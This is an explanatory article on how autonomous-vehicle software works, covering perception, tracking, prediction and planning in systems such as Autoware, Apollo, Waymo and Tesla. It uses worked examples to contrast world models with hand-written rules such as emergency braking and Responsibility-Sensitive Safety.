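# World Models and Fixed Rules in Autonomous-Vehicle Software: What the Architectural Evidence Shows

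## How driving software turns sensor data into motion

An automated car runs software that reads the car's sensors many times a second and sets the steering, accelerator and brakes. Some of this software consists of rules written by hand, such as stopping at a red light, and some consists of neural networks trained on examples. Many systems also keep an internal model of the surroundings, which is a record of nearby cars and people that the software uses to forecast where they will go. Most systems combine these approaches. An outsider might want to know which combination the cars on the road use, and whether knowing it helps to predict how a car will fail in conditions it has not met before.

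In its *Safety Report* (2020), the robotaxi company Waymo described driving as four questions any human driver must answer: where am I, what is around me, what will happen next, and what should I do? Engineers call the corresponding jobs localisation, perception, prediction and planning. A fifth job, control, turns the plan into movements of the wheel and pedals. In a modular system, each job has its own program, which passes a defined output to the next program.

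### Sensors and maps

Cameras capture colour and detail, so they can read traffic lights and signs, but the software has to infer distance from a flat image. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, and works in rain, fog and snow. A high-definition map is a detailed record, made in advance, of lanes, kerbs, crosswalks and signals. The car matches live sensor data against the map to work out its exact position. Not every car has all of these. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) contrasts Waymo's robotaxis, which combine cameras, lidar and radar, with Tesla's, which rely on cameras alone.

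### One pedestrian, step by step

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb at a crosswalk as a car approaches. We can follow what happens next in Autoware, an open-source driving system, because its developers publish how every part works. Commercial systems differ from Autoware, some only in detail and others a great deal.

Perception comes first. Autoware's *Perception component design* lists its inputs as camera images, lidar points, radar data, the map and the car's own position. Detectors, many of them neural networks, find objects and label them, for example as pedestrians. A tracker links these detections over time, gives each object an identity number and estimates its velocity. It can also keep tracking an object that the detectors briefly miss. Perception outputs a list of objects, the state of the traffic lights and a grid that marks blind spots.

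That running record is the system's state estimate, and it can include objects the sensors cannot currently detect. Waymo (2021) gave the example of a car that disappears behind a truck on a freeway. The software still accounts for the hidden car before changing lanes.

Prediction uses the tracked pedestrian and the map to produce possible future paths for the pedestrian, each with a probability. Here the likely path leads across the road.

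Planning software has to decide how the car should respond to a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Autoware's *Crosswalk* module finds the point where their paths meet and compares how long each would take to reach it. If the times are close, the module puts a stop point in the car's path. In the example settings, the car may go first only if it would arrive more than 4 seconds before the pedestrian. It may continue behind the pedestrian without a planned stop only if the pedestrian would arrive more than 13 seconds before the car.

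For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second, 30 metres from the meeting point, needs 3 seconds to reach it. A pedestrian 3 metres from that point, walking at 1.5 metres per second, needs 2 seconds. Neither margin is met, so the car plans to stop. If the pedestrian were 12 metres away and needed 8 seconds, the car would go first.

Many exceptions apply to this comparison. The car yields only when the pedestrian signal is green or unknown. If someone stands by the crosswalk without crossing, the car waits for a set time and then drives on. One optional setting makes the car ignore stationary "pedestrians" that suddenly appear at crosswalks with signals, because the detectors sometimes mistake a tree or a pole for a person. The module also assumes the car will hold a constant speed, because the software has not yet planned the car's speed. Autoware's developers list this assumption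 as a known cause of decisions that are too aggressive or too cautious.

The planner outputs a trajectory, which is a list of positions, speeds and accelerations that usually covers the next 10 seconds at intervals of a tenth of a second, according to Autoware's *Planning component design*. A separate validation layer checks the trajectory before the car follows it.

Control is the last step. In Autoware's *Control component design*, a program takes the trajectory and computes targets for the front tyres' angle and its rate of change, and for the car's speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). A separate gate limits abnormal values, such as a sudden change of steering. An adapter then uses a table made for that model of car to convert the acceleration into pedal positions, and the car brakes.

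Autoware's documentation calls this its "rule-based" stack, though neural networks handle much of the perception. A single setting replaces the rule-based planner with a learned one, while the route planner and the validation layer keep running.

### How a network learns to drive

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations containing many adjustable numbers. Engineers train it by showing it examples, measuring how wrong its output is, and adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce the error. In a modular system, they can train each network separately for its own task. They train an end-to-end network as a whole, using errors in the driving to adjust every part, including the parts that first process the sensor data.

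Imitation learning trains driving software to copy human drivers, using examples that pair what a car's sensors recorded with what the driver did next. Fleets collect these recordings in bulk. Nebot and Berrio Perez think the method explains why systems trained this way feel natural to ride in.

A network that learns from recordings of good drivers is trained on few examples of getting out of trouble, because good drivers seldom get into it. If the network drifts slightly towards the kerb, the view no longer resembles its training data, so its next decision is a little worse and it drifts further. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of why driving models fail at simple turns, describes errors that compound in this way, as does *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research literature.

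In reinforcement learning, the network learns by trying out actions, often in simulation, rather than by copying examples. It receives a numerical reward for results such as keeping clear of other road users, and training makes the rewarded choices more likely. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common two-phase recipe in which the network first reaches ordinary competence through imitation, then trains by reinforcement on rare and dangerous cases, many of them synthetic. They expect the second phase to make cars safer than human drivers, but concede that it depends on a well-designed reward and a faithful simulator.

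Written rules can also enter through training. *LaWanle* lists several recent networks trained with scores that a rule-based program gave to possible trajectories. Such a network may be cautious at crosswalks because of a rule in the scoring program, even if its own code contains no such rule.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test feeds recorded driving to the software and measures how far its proposed path lies from the one the human took. The proposed path doesn't affect the next image, which comes from the recording. In a closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, the software's choice moves the car and so determines what the sensors receive next. *CriticalScenes* (2026), which builds collision scenarios from ordinary recordings, points out that a path can look reasonable compared with the recorded one but turn out differently once the car keeps replanning from each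 new position.

*ContinualDrive* (2026) compared twelve retrained versions of one learned planner with the original. A developer who approved every version with a lower open-loop error than the original would have released six, whichever of two error measures they used. The two measures select slightly different sets of six, which together contain seven versions. All seven scored worse than the original on every closed-loop measure, although the drop was statistically detectable for only three. In one run, the average error over an eight-second path fell by about 1.5 metres, while the main closed-loop score worsened from 0.528 to 0.454.

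Open-loop scores can still help predict closed-loop results. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight planners that had results on both kinds of test. Their ranking on a composite open-loop score, which counts safety, progress and comfort, was close to their closed-loop ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Some pairs swapped places. Very cautious planners did well in the open-loop test but lost points in closed loop for driving too slowly or running out of time. Eight planners is a small sample, and simulation differs from real driving, so neither kind of test establishes how a car will behave in traffic.

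### Who is responsible for the driving

The engineering association SAE International sorts automated driving into levels in its standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 2, which is driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, *Levels of Automation*). At Level 4, the system does all of the driving and, if something goes wrong, brings the car to a safe state without needing a human to take over.

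Level 4 applies only within a restricted operating area, which engineers call the operational design domain. *Driving Automation Definitions*, by Newly Possible, describes it as when and where a feature is designed to function, such as one neighbourhood in good weather. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that Waymo started in Austin, Texas, inside a fixed boundary and widened it as results came in. They also use the industry label "L2++" for systems that can drive a whole city trip under supervision but are still driver assistance.

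The levels describe who is responsible, not how the software works, so the same network could run at Level 2 or Level 4. The public sees different evidence at each level, however, because when a Level 2 driver takes the wheel, nobody learns what the software would have done next.

Driverless cars also get help from remote staff. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares this assistance to phoning a friend. The car's software sends a question about a confusing scene and a person answers, but the software remains in control throughout. Waymo's *Advice, not control* reports that about 70 remote staff were on duty in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. With roughly one person for every 43 cars, there were too few staff to be steering them all.

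Tesla gives its remote staff more power. It told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which published *Remote Back Seat Operators*, that these staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, a UA.News article citing the news site Electrek, counted five collisions after a remote operator had taken over. Waymo has described one exception to its policy, a tool for moving a blocked car forward at up to 2 miles per hour, and said it had used the tool only in training.

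Markey's office asked seven companies how often their remote staff step in, and all seven refused to answer. Someone who watches a robotaxi get through roadworks therefore cannot tell how much of the solution came from the software. The companies also said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the office's report cites a finding by federal crash investigators that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

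### Why the question is hard to answer from outside

Production code is mostly secret. Guan and colleagues left purely proprietary systems out of their survey when too little technical information was available to compare them, so the research literature has the least detail on some of the software that carries the most passengers.

Guan and colleagues call "end-to-end" an overloaded term. In its narrowest sense, it means a network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. Current research also applies it to systems with object lists, maps of occupied space and safety filters, provided that training ties the learned parts to the final driving plan. "World model" is used at least as broadly, for anything from a program that scores possible paths inside the car to a video generator that runs only in a data centre. Two companies can therefore use the same term in their publicity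 to describe different systems.

Behaviour is also an ambiguous guide to how the software works, because an onlooker would see the same stop whichever method produced it. The car that stopped for the pedestrian might have compared two arrival times, as Autoware's rule does. It might have run a network trained to copy thousands of human drivers stopping at crosswalks, or one that forecast the result of driving on and rejected that option. An emergency-braking program might also have overridden a planner that failed to account for the pedestrian.

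A good test score also doesn't show how a network chose its path. Guan and colleagues describe networks that do well on open-loop tests by relying on the car's own speed and recent motion, with little use of the camera images. On a straight road, that shortcut gives nearly the same path as careful perception.

An observer needs either documents from the developer or a situation in which the designs would act differently to tell them apart. Suppose the pedestrian walks behind a parked van just before stepping out. Software that maintains a state estimate can keep slowing for someone it no longer detects. A reactive policy, which maps current sensor data to an action and keeps no record of the past, can respond only to the van. This test is imperfect because a reactive network may have learned to slow down beside parked vans.

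## What counts as a world model and what counts as a fixed rule

Software that still tracks the pedestrian behind the van keeps different information from one moment to the next than software that responds only to the van. Three short formulas express this difference exactly and help clarify the terms "world model" and "fixed rule", each of which people use for at least four different things.

### Reacting, keeping a record, predicting

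A reactive policy has the form

a = π(o)

The observation o is everything the sensors deliver at a given moment. The action a might be a steering angle and a brake pressure. The policy π is the procedure that turns the observation into the action, and it can be three lines of code or a network with billions of adjustable numbers. The policy has no other input, so if the same observation arrives twice, it produces the same action both times, whatever happened in between.

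A state estimate needs more inputs:

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The subscript t counts time steps, so t − 1 means one step ago. The procedure f computes sₜ, the system's current record of its surroundings, from the previous record, the car's last action and the new observation. The last action matters because driving a metre forward brings every parked car ahead a metre closer. *Dr. Strategy* (2024), which trains software agents inside a learned simulator, uses a learned version of f with the same three inputs. Each record feeds into the next, so a road user can stay in the record while hidden.

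Action-conditioned prediction looks forward:

p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The p stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The formula assigns a probability to each possible next record, given the current record and the action the car takes now. Software can repeat this step to predict several seconds ahead, both for braking and for carrying on, and compare the results. Without aₜ, the formula becomes p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ), which forecasts the next record without taking the car's possible actions into account.

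Not all papers use these letters the same way. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, reserves s for the true state of the world, which no sensor fully captures, and uses b for the system's belief about it. In the formulas above, s is the system's record, which can be wrong.

Many networks receive a short stack of recent images instead of a single one. They can estimate speeds from the stack, but if a road user stays out of sight for longer than the stack covers, the input no longer includes that road user.

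### A cyclist behind a van

Suppose a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second passes behind a parked van, is out of sight for 2 seconds, and then emerges directly in the path of a car. When the cyclist disappears, the car is 20 metres from the point where the cyclist will emerge and is travelling at 10 metres per second, so both will reach it in 2 seconds.

A car's braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, this car needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. It has to start braking while it is still 10 metres away, within 1 second of the cyclist's disappearance.

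During that second, a reactive policy's input contains a van but no cyclist. By the time the cyclist reappears, the car has covered all 20 metres and has no room to brake.

Software with a state estimate still has the cyclist's last known speed and position, 10 metres from the car's path. As soon as the cyclist disappears, the software can use this to predict that the cyclist will be 5 metres from the path after one second and in it after two, when the car will hit the cyclist unless it brakes. The car must start braking within the first second to stop in time. If it starts half a second later than that, it will still be doing about 7 metres per second when it reaches the cyclist. It can brake half as hard and still stop in time if it starts at once.

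The record may be wrong, because the cyclist might stop behind the van or turn round. An error of 1 metre per second in the estimated speed becomes a position error of 2 metres after 2 seconds. Action-conditioned prediction lets the planner compare braking unnecessarily with carrying on into a likely collision. A written rule could also handle this case. The car and the cyclist would arrive at the same time, so a comparison like the one in Autoware's crosswalk module would stop the car, provided the record still contained the cyclist.

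The car could also have avoided this crash without memory, by approaching more slowly. At 5 metres per second, it would have been 10 metres away when the cyclist emerged and would have needed only 2.5 metres to stop. A reactive policy that always slows down beside parked vans would be safe here, and so would a planner that allows for road users it has never detected. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that places imaginary "phantom vehicles" in the areas its sensors can't see, calculates everywhere they could go, and turns the result into speed limits for the car.

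That approach covers a cyclist who was behind the van from the start, whom a record would miss because the car had never detected them. This situation is common enough that *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions* (2026), a protocol from Euro NCAP, the European body that rates new cars, includes a test in which a cyclist crosses from behind an obstruction.

### Four meanings of "world model"

The idea of a world model is older than self-driving cars. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, Craik proposed in 1943 that living things carry "working models" of the physical world in their minds and use them to try out actions before taking them. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) gave the term its modern use in AI. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the design to a 1990 paper by Schmidhuber and credits the 2018 paper with making it work on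 images at scale.

Ha and Schmidhuber built a player for simple video games out of three networks. The first compresses each image into a short list of numbers, z. The second carries a memory, h, from step to step and predicts the next z from the current z, the memory and the action, written P(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ). These two networks form what the paper calls the world model. The third, a very small controller, chooses the action.

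In a car-racing game, a controller that received only the compressed current image was a reactive policy. It wobbled, missed sharp corners and averaged 632 points, short of the 900 that counts as solving the game. Adding the memory h as an input raised the score to 906. Part of the gain may have come from the controller's larger size, since a bigger controller without the memory reached 788. Even with the memory, the controller never ran the predictor ahead to compare possible turns. It drove better because the memory had been trained for prediction and so held information about what was likely to come next.

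Ha and Schmidhuber also tried a shooting game in which the player dodges fireballs. This time they trained the controller entirely inside the predictor's imitation of the game. It then survived about 1,100 time steps in the real game, which counts as solved at 750. When they almost eliminated the randomness in the imitation, however, its monsters stopped shooting. Controllers trained in that version scored 2,086 out of a possible 2,100 inside it but only 193 in the real game, slightly less than random play.

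The original paper therefore already used "world model" for both a memory the software uses as it acts and a simulator it trains in. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) treats these as two modes of one system, real-world interaction and "latent imagination". In writing about cars, the term now has four meanings.

The term "world model" can mean a scene record, which is only a state estimate. *AI and World Models* (2026) quotes the researcher Gary Marcus, who defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of some set of entities. Autoware's list of tracked objects fits that definition.

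Other writers use "world model" to mean a traffic forecast, which predicts where other road users will go, such as the possible paths Autoware computes for a pedestrian. This kind of forecast leaves out the car's own influence on those road users. If the car edges into a gap in traffic, the driver behind may brake to let it in, and the forecast can't represent that response.

An action-conditioned predictor, which predicts how a scene will change under different actions of the car, can count as a world model if the car uses it while driving. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reserves the term "world model" for such predictors. *VGGT-VLA-World* (2026) calls them "world-action models" and uses "world model" for models that forecast from past observations. DriveWorld-VLA is a research system that predicts the results of possible actions. According to *World Model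 for Robot Learning* (2026), it uses these predictions to guide driving and saves computing time by not generating images of the future.

A predictor can take an action as input without using it. *Does the Action Matter?* (2026) describes a failure in which a predictor continues the motion it has observed and treats the action as optional. If it makes the same forecast for braking and accelerating, it is in practice only forecasting traffic.

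The remaining meaning is a simulator that developers use to train or test driving software. The car can't use it on the road. Some of these simulators generate artificial video, as GAIA-1 does in response to driving actions. When a company says it has a world model in this sense, it isn't describing the software that runs in its cars.

Researchers have proposed neater ways to classify world models. A 2026 survey also titled *World Models* proposes separating "predictive world models", which forecast under given actions and support decisions, from "generative world simulators", which produce realistic sensor data. Fei-Fei Li sorts world models by their output: renderers produce images, simulators predict the next state, and planners propose actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* objects that a single internal model could produce all three outputs.

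To predict how a car will fail, it helps to know whether the software uses the world model during training or while driving. A training simulator might generate a thousand scenes with hidden cyclists, but it contains no record of the cyclist who is behind a particular van now. Training in the simulator may also build a world model inside the driving network, a possibility researchers investigate by examining the network's internal activity.

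### Four meanings of "fixed rule"

The simplest kind of rule is a trigger, a condition on a sensor reading that sets off an action. In *Test Results of the Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB) Module in Real Life*, engineers working with Autoware describe switching on a module that holds a stopped car in place when an obstacle is in front of it.

Rules can also act inside a planner, as penalties or priorities. A planner that compares possible paths scores each one on factors that engineers choose. Suppose each second of delay adds a penalty of 1 point and passing within a metre of a cyclist adds 50. Waiting behind the cyclist for 6 seconds then carries a smaller penalty than squeezing past, but waiting for a minute carries a larger one. A priority is stricter because it ranks one consideration above another, however large the other grows.

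A hard limit applies to a finished plan. For example, Autoware's *Predicted Path Checker* compares the car's planned path with the predicted positions of other objects. If it finds a collision within braking distance, it reports an error that leads to an emergency stop.

The same precaution can work as a hard limit or as part of the planning. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill with a stationary vehicle hidden on the other side. One version of the planner had a safety filter that checked its plans for collisions with possible hidden objects. Another version slowed the car before the crest, so the filter did not have to intervene and the car could stop when the vehicle came into view. The speed limits that Zheng and colleagues derive from phantom vehicles also apply during planning, but they are as strict as a hard limit because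 the planner can't exceed them to shorten the trip.

People sometimes also call a trained network a fixed rule because its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same after training. But nobody wrote its responses, and an engineer can't look up the line of code that makes it stop for cyclists. A network with fixed weights can also respond differently to the same input. In the racing game, the same image could lead to different actions because the memory h changed from moment to moment. Of the four meanings, only the other three (triggers, costs or priorities, and hard limits) are written rules.

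Some early developers of driving networks described rival systems as "fixed". In *ALVINN*, his 1988 paper on a network that steered a van, Dean Pomerleau complained that other systems relied on a fixed and inflexible algorithm for finding the road. Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich built one of the systems he listed. The group wrote its software by hand, but that software made predictions continually, whereas Pomerleau's network learned from examples and made none.

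### Two separate questions

Engineers can write the behaviour of driving software or training can produce it, and in either case the software may or may not keep a record and make forecasts. Real systems exist for all four combinations, although contrasting world models with fixed rules suggests that written software is reactive and learned software is predictive.

| | Reactive, or close to it | Predictive |
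|---|---|---|
| **Written** | Autoware's module that holds a stopped car in place | Dickmanns's cars |
| **Learned** | ALVINN | DriveWorld-VLA |

A complete car usually belongs in more than one cell, as Autoware's mix of learned detectors and written planning shows.

### Dickmanns's cars

Dickmanns's group at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich built vehicles that drove themselves using cameras. Their five-tonne van reached 96 km/h on an empty stretch of motorway in 1987. In 1994, two Mercedes saloons drove in normal three-lane traffic near Paris at up to 130 km/h, as Dickmanns recalls in *Evolution of the "4-D Approach" to Dynamic Vision for Vehicles* (2024). The following year, one of the cars drove itself for about 95% of a roughly 1,600 km trip to Denmark.

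Dickmanns explained how the software worked in *Vehicles Capable of Dynamic Vision* (1997). Engineers wrote equations for how vehicles move. Starting from the latest state estimate, the software used these equations to predict where each nearby vehicle would be one video frame later, then used geometry to calculate where its edges should appear in the image. It searched for the edges there and used any gap between the predicted and measured positions to correct the estimate. It repeated this cycle up to 25 times a second. Using the predictions to guide the search made the image processing 10 to 100 times more efficient. In the notation above, this is sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) with a hand-written f.

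A later version could swing its cameras quickly from one object to another. The images blurred during each swing, so for a fraction of a second the vehicle had to rely on its predictions alone.

The software could also predict further ahead. It stored standard manoeuvres, such as a lane change, as sequences of steering movements, and it could simulate several of them and compare the outcomes. This is action-conditioned prediction, and it was also written by hand. The evidence for this part is thinner, because Dickmanns described the component that assessed situations and chose manoeuvres as still under development in 1997, and a human had to approve each lane change in the Paris demonstration.

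A good motion model didn't make up for missing information. The black-and-white cameras couldn't distinguish yellow roadworks markings from the white ones underneath, so the cars couldn't handle construction sites. Vehicles that cut in from close by also caused problems, because the cameras detected them too late.

### ALVINN

ALVINN, short for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network, steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. The first version had 1,217 inputs. Of these, 960 came from a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and 256 from a laser rangefinder. The remaining input recorded whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and it was the network's only memory. The output was one of 45 steering directions.

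Pomerleau soon removed the memory input because the network followed roads accurately without it. That made the network a purely reactive policy, a = π(o). The new version, which Pomerleau described in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, had only five units between its input and output. It learned to follow a road from about five minutes of human driving and then drove at up to 20 miles per hour.

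Two of ALVINN's failures show why the classification needs two questions. At a fork, the first version could produce a direction for each branch, and its steering command often swung between them because the system was nearly reactive and kept no record of the branch it had favoured a moment earlier. The other failure came from learning. On a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right, a later network learned to steer mainly by the ditch. It drove well in the direction it had trained on but swerved from side to side in the other direction, where the ditch was on its left.

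Pomerleau also built what would now be called a hybrid system. It combined two networks, one that followed the road using a camera and one that avoided obstacles using a laser. Under a written priority rule, the road-following network steered unless the obstacle network output a sharp turn.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking looks like a very simple trigger. In its traditional form, the car warns the driver or brakes when the time to collision falls below a set limit. The time to collision is the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed, so a car moving at 10 metres per second has 2 seconds when it is 20 metres from a stationary obstacle.

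Even the time-to-collision calculation contains a forecast, because Euro NCAP's *AEB C2C Test Protocol* (2017) defines it on the assumption that both vehicles keep their present speed. The result is misleading when that assumption fails. Two cars driving 20 metres apart at the same speed have no closing speed, so their time to collision is infinite, even at the instant when the driver in front starts to brake hard. *Optimizing Collision Warnings* (2026) criticises the measure for assuming constant speed and ignoring how well a particular vehicle can brake. It proposes using "time to brake" as the trigger instead, which keeps the rule but improves the model it relies on.

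Autoware's emergency-braking module has a somewhat larger model. *Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)* describes how the module projects the car's own path 1.5 seconds ahead and finds the nearest obstacle in it. The module estimates the obstacle's speed from successive positions and takes the median of recent estimates, so it has a short memory. It then calculates a minimum safe distance, which for a vehicle ahead that is moving away is the distance the car covers during a one-second response time, plus its braking distance, minus the other vehicle's braking distance, plus a 2-metre margin. If the actual distance is shorter, the module calls for an emergency stop.

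Engineers built into that formula a forecast of what will happen if the car brakes. The module is therefore a written trigger based on a small motion model. It wouldn't save the cyclist behind the van, because it checks for collisions only with obstacles in or right beside the car's projected path.

*Test Results of the Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB) Module in Real Life* describes a trial in which a vehicle using the default settings drove towards an obstacle at 10 km/h and hit it. The engineers found that the projected path, the forecast that the braking trigger relies on, was too short. The default values in Autoware's documentation show how this can happen. At 10 km/h, a 1.5-second path reaches about 4.2 metres, while the formula requires a stop about 6.1 metres from a stationary obstacle. The car was therefore already too close when the obstacle entered the projected path, even though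 the trigger worked as written.

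## Modular systems and their written rules

Modular driving software pairs rules with forecasts in many places, as in Autoware's emergency braking, and open-source code shows where. Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese internet company Baidu, divides the work much as Autoware does, with a separate routing module that picks the series of lanes to the destination.

### Tracking with a Kalman filter

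The tracker matches new detections to existing tracks, each of which is the running record of one object. According to Autoware's *multi_object_tracker*, the software scores possible pairings and picks the combination with the best total. Engineers have ruled out some pairings in advance by setting a maximum distance between a detection and a track. The default maximum ranges from 1 to 5 metres, depending on the types of object involved.

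A Kalman filter then combines the track with the new detection. For a single quantity, such as a cyclist's distance from the car's path, one cycle looks like this:

x⁻ = x + vΔt

K = P / (P + R)

x′ = x⁻ + K(z − x⁻)

The filter predicts the new distance, x⁻, from the last estimate x, the velocity v and the elapsed time Δt. It then moves that prediction a fraction K of the way towards the measured distance z to get the updated estimate x′. K depends on the variance (average squared error) of the prediction, P, and that of the measurement, R. A noisy detector makes R large and K small, so the updated estimate stays closer to the prediction.

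Suppose the record puts the cyclist 10 metres from the car's path, approaching it at 5 metres per second. A tenth of a second later, the filter predicts 9.5 metres, but the detector measures 9.8. If P is 0.04 and R is 0.12, K is 0.25 and the new estimate is 9.5 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 9.575 metres. While the cyclist is out of sight, the filter predicts without measurements, so P grows with each step. If P has reached 0.36 by the time the cyclist reappears, K is 0.75 and the next detection gets three times the weight. Real trackers do the same for position, speed and heading together.

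A Kalman filter is a hand-written version of the procedure f that updates a state estimate. Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram (2026), in *CANMOT*, still call Kalman tracking a strong baseline for automated driving. They criticise most practical systems for using the same noise settings for every kind of road user, which treats a pedestrian and a lorry as equally hard to predict. The robotaxi developer Motional reports that its trackers have failed after detection errors and when objects were hidden. It notes that the filter relies only on the most recent state, and argues for learned trackers.

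Written rules also determine how long an object stays in the record. By default, Autoware drops a track after 1 second without a new detection. The cyclist in the earlier example spent 2 seconds behind the van. With this setting, the cyclist would stay in the record just long enough for the car to start braking, then drop out, leaving the planner with no tracked object to brake for. Autoware has a separate module that slows the car near places where a hidden road user could emerge, but it is off by default.

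The tracker must also handle changing labels, because a detector may label the same person a pedestrian in one frame and a cyclist in the next. Autoware runs a pedestrian model and a bicycle model side by side, so the track continues when the label changes. Its default matching table also lets a track switch between car, truck, bus and trailer, but not between this group and the pedestrian and bicycle group. An "unknown" object can't join either group.

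### Traffic law, maps and state machines

Autoware's world model, in the sense of a scene record, includes more than the tracked objects. The high-definition map supplies its fixed parts, including rights of way. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* compares the map to a sensor that can see beyond the line of sight. The prediction module adds a traffic forecast to the record.

The software applies traffic law through rules that use this record. Autoware's *Behavior Velocity Planner* describes a program that adjusts the car's speed using separate modules for different situations. To stop at a line, for example, the program calculates where the rear axle must stop for the front of the car to be at the line. The stop-line module takes the line's position from the map, so a line that road workers painted after the survey has no effect on it. The module for entering a public road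 from private land makes the car stop once, and the intersection module checks for other vehicles.

Apollo organises its rules as a state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of modes and switches between them when written conditions are met. According to 42how's *Analysis of Baidu Apollo 7.0 Planning Algorithm Framework (Dry Goods)*, each driving scenario, such as following a lane or getting out of a dead end, has one or more stages, and each stage runs a list of tasks. Autoware more simply switches between lane driving and parking.

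Engineers have to decide beforehand what the car should do when it has no permitted option. Apollo's *Class Architecture and Overview* lists an emergency-stop signal that the planner sends when, for instance, the car cannot obey the traffic rules. The written response is therefore to stop, which may be safe at a blocked junction but dangerous on a motorway.

### Choosing a path with a cost function

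After the rules have set a stopping point or a speed limit, the planner still has to choose an exact path. It usually adds up the penalties for each candidate in a cost function, such as

J = w₁D + w₂S

D measures how far the path strays from the middle of the lane, and S measures how sharply the car has to steer. Engineers choose the weights w₁ and w₂. Suppose one path around a bend stays close to the middle but needs sharp steering, with D = 1 and S = 6. Another cuts the corner smoothly, with D = 4 and S = 2. With both weights at 1, the costs are 7 and 6, so the car cuts the corner. If an engineer doubles w₁, the costs become 8 and 10, and the car stays close to the middle. The weights therefore determine whether the car cuts the corner, even though the code contains no explicit instruction about doing so.

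Hard limits apply alongside the cost functions. Autoware's path optimiser keeps the car within a drivable area and can stop it if no path fits. Another program then limits sideways acceleration in bends. If that limit were 1 metre per second squared, a bend with a radius of 25 metres would limit the car's speed to √(1 × 25) = 5 metres per second.

Apollo 7.0 also plans the path before the speed. Dividing planning into steps makes each step easier to write, but Autoware's developers concede that it makes driving worse. The part that decides what to do has no information about the detailed motion that would result, so its decisions are usually conservative.

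### A formula for following distance

Researchers at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, wanted a rule whose safety they could prove. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argued that test driving could never provide enough evidence of safety. To show a fatality rate of one per billion hours, a thousandth of their figure for human drivers, a fleet would need to drive about 30 billion miles, and it would have to start over after any change to the planning software.

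Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematics. It covers rules such as not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is limited. For a car following another, the minimum safe distance is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car and v_f is the speed of the front car. The rear car has a response time ρ, during which it may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. The first three terms add up to the rear car's worst-case stopping distance, and the last term is the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

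Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10 + 0.375 metres before it brakes. By then it is travelling at 21.5 metres per second and needs another 21.5² / 8 = 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres. The minimum distance is therefore 10 + 0.375 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres, slightly more than a two-second gap.

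If the gap falls below that distance, the rear car must start braking at b or harder within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A proof by induction shows that the rear car never hits the one in front, because it starts from a safe gap and each time the gap becomes unsafe, the required response ends without a collision. With several cars nearby, the software calculates a limit for each and obeys the strictest. For two cars approaching head-on in one lane, the formula adds both stopping distances, which total about 136 metres with the same values and both cars braking at 4.

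The rule does not depend on how the rest of the software works, so a validation layer could apply it to a written or a learned planner. Like Autoware's emergency-braking formula, the rule contains a small forecast. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) notes that the worst-case assumption removes the need to estimate other drivers' intentions.

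The proof holds only if its assumptions do, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the most important weakness is that the rear car can't determine how hard the front car can brake. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 instead of 8, it stops 5 metres sooner, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at about 6 metres per second. A front car that runs into something solid stops even more abruptly. Setting B to infinity would cover every case, but the rear car would then have to treat all traffic ahead as stationary and keep 68 metres back. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because it would obstruct normal traffic, and they want regulators to choose the values.

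The right values also depend on the road. If a wet surface halves both braking figures, the minimum distance rises from 43 to about 76 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for different settings in rain, ice and snow, but the car must then recognise that the road is slippery. The formula also treats the other road user's position and speed as known. They address sensing errors separately, proposing independent sensing systems that can each detect an object.

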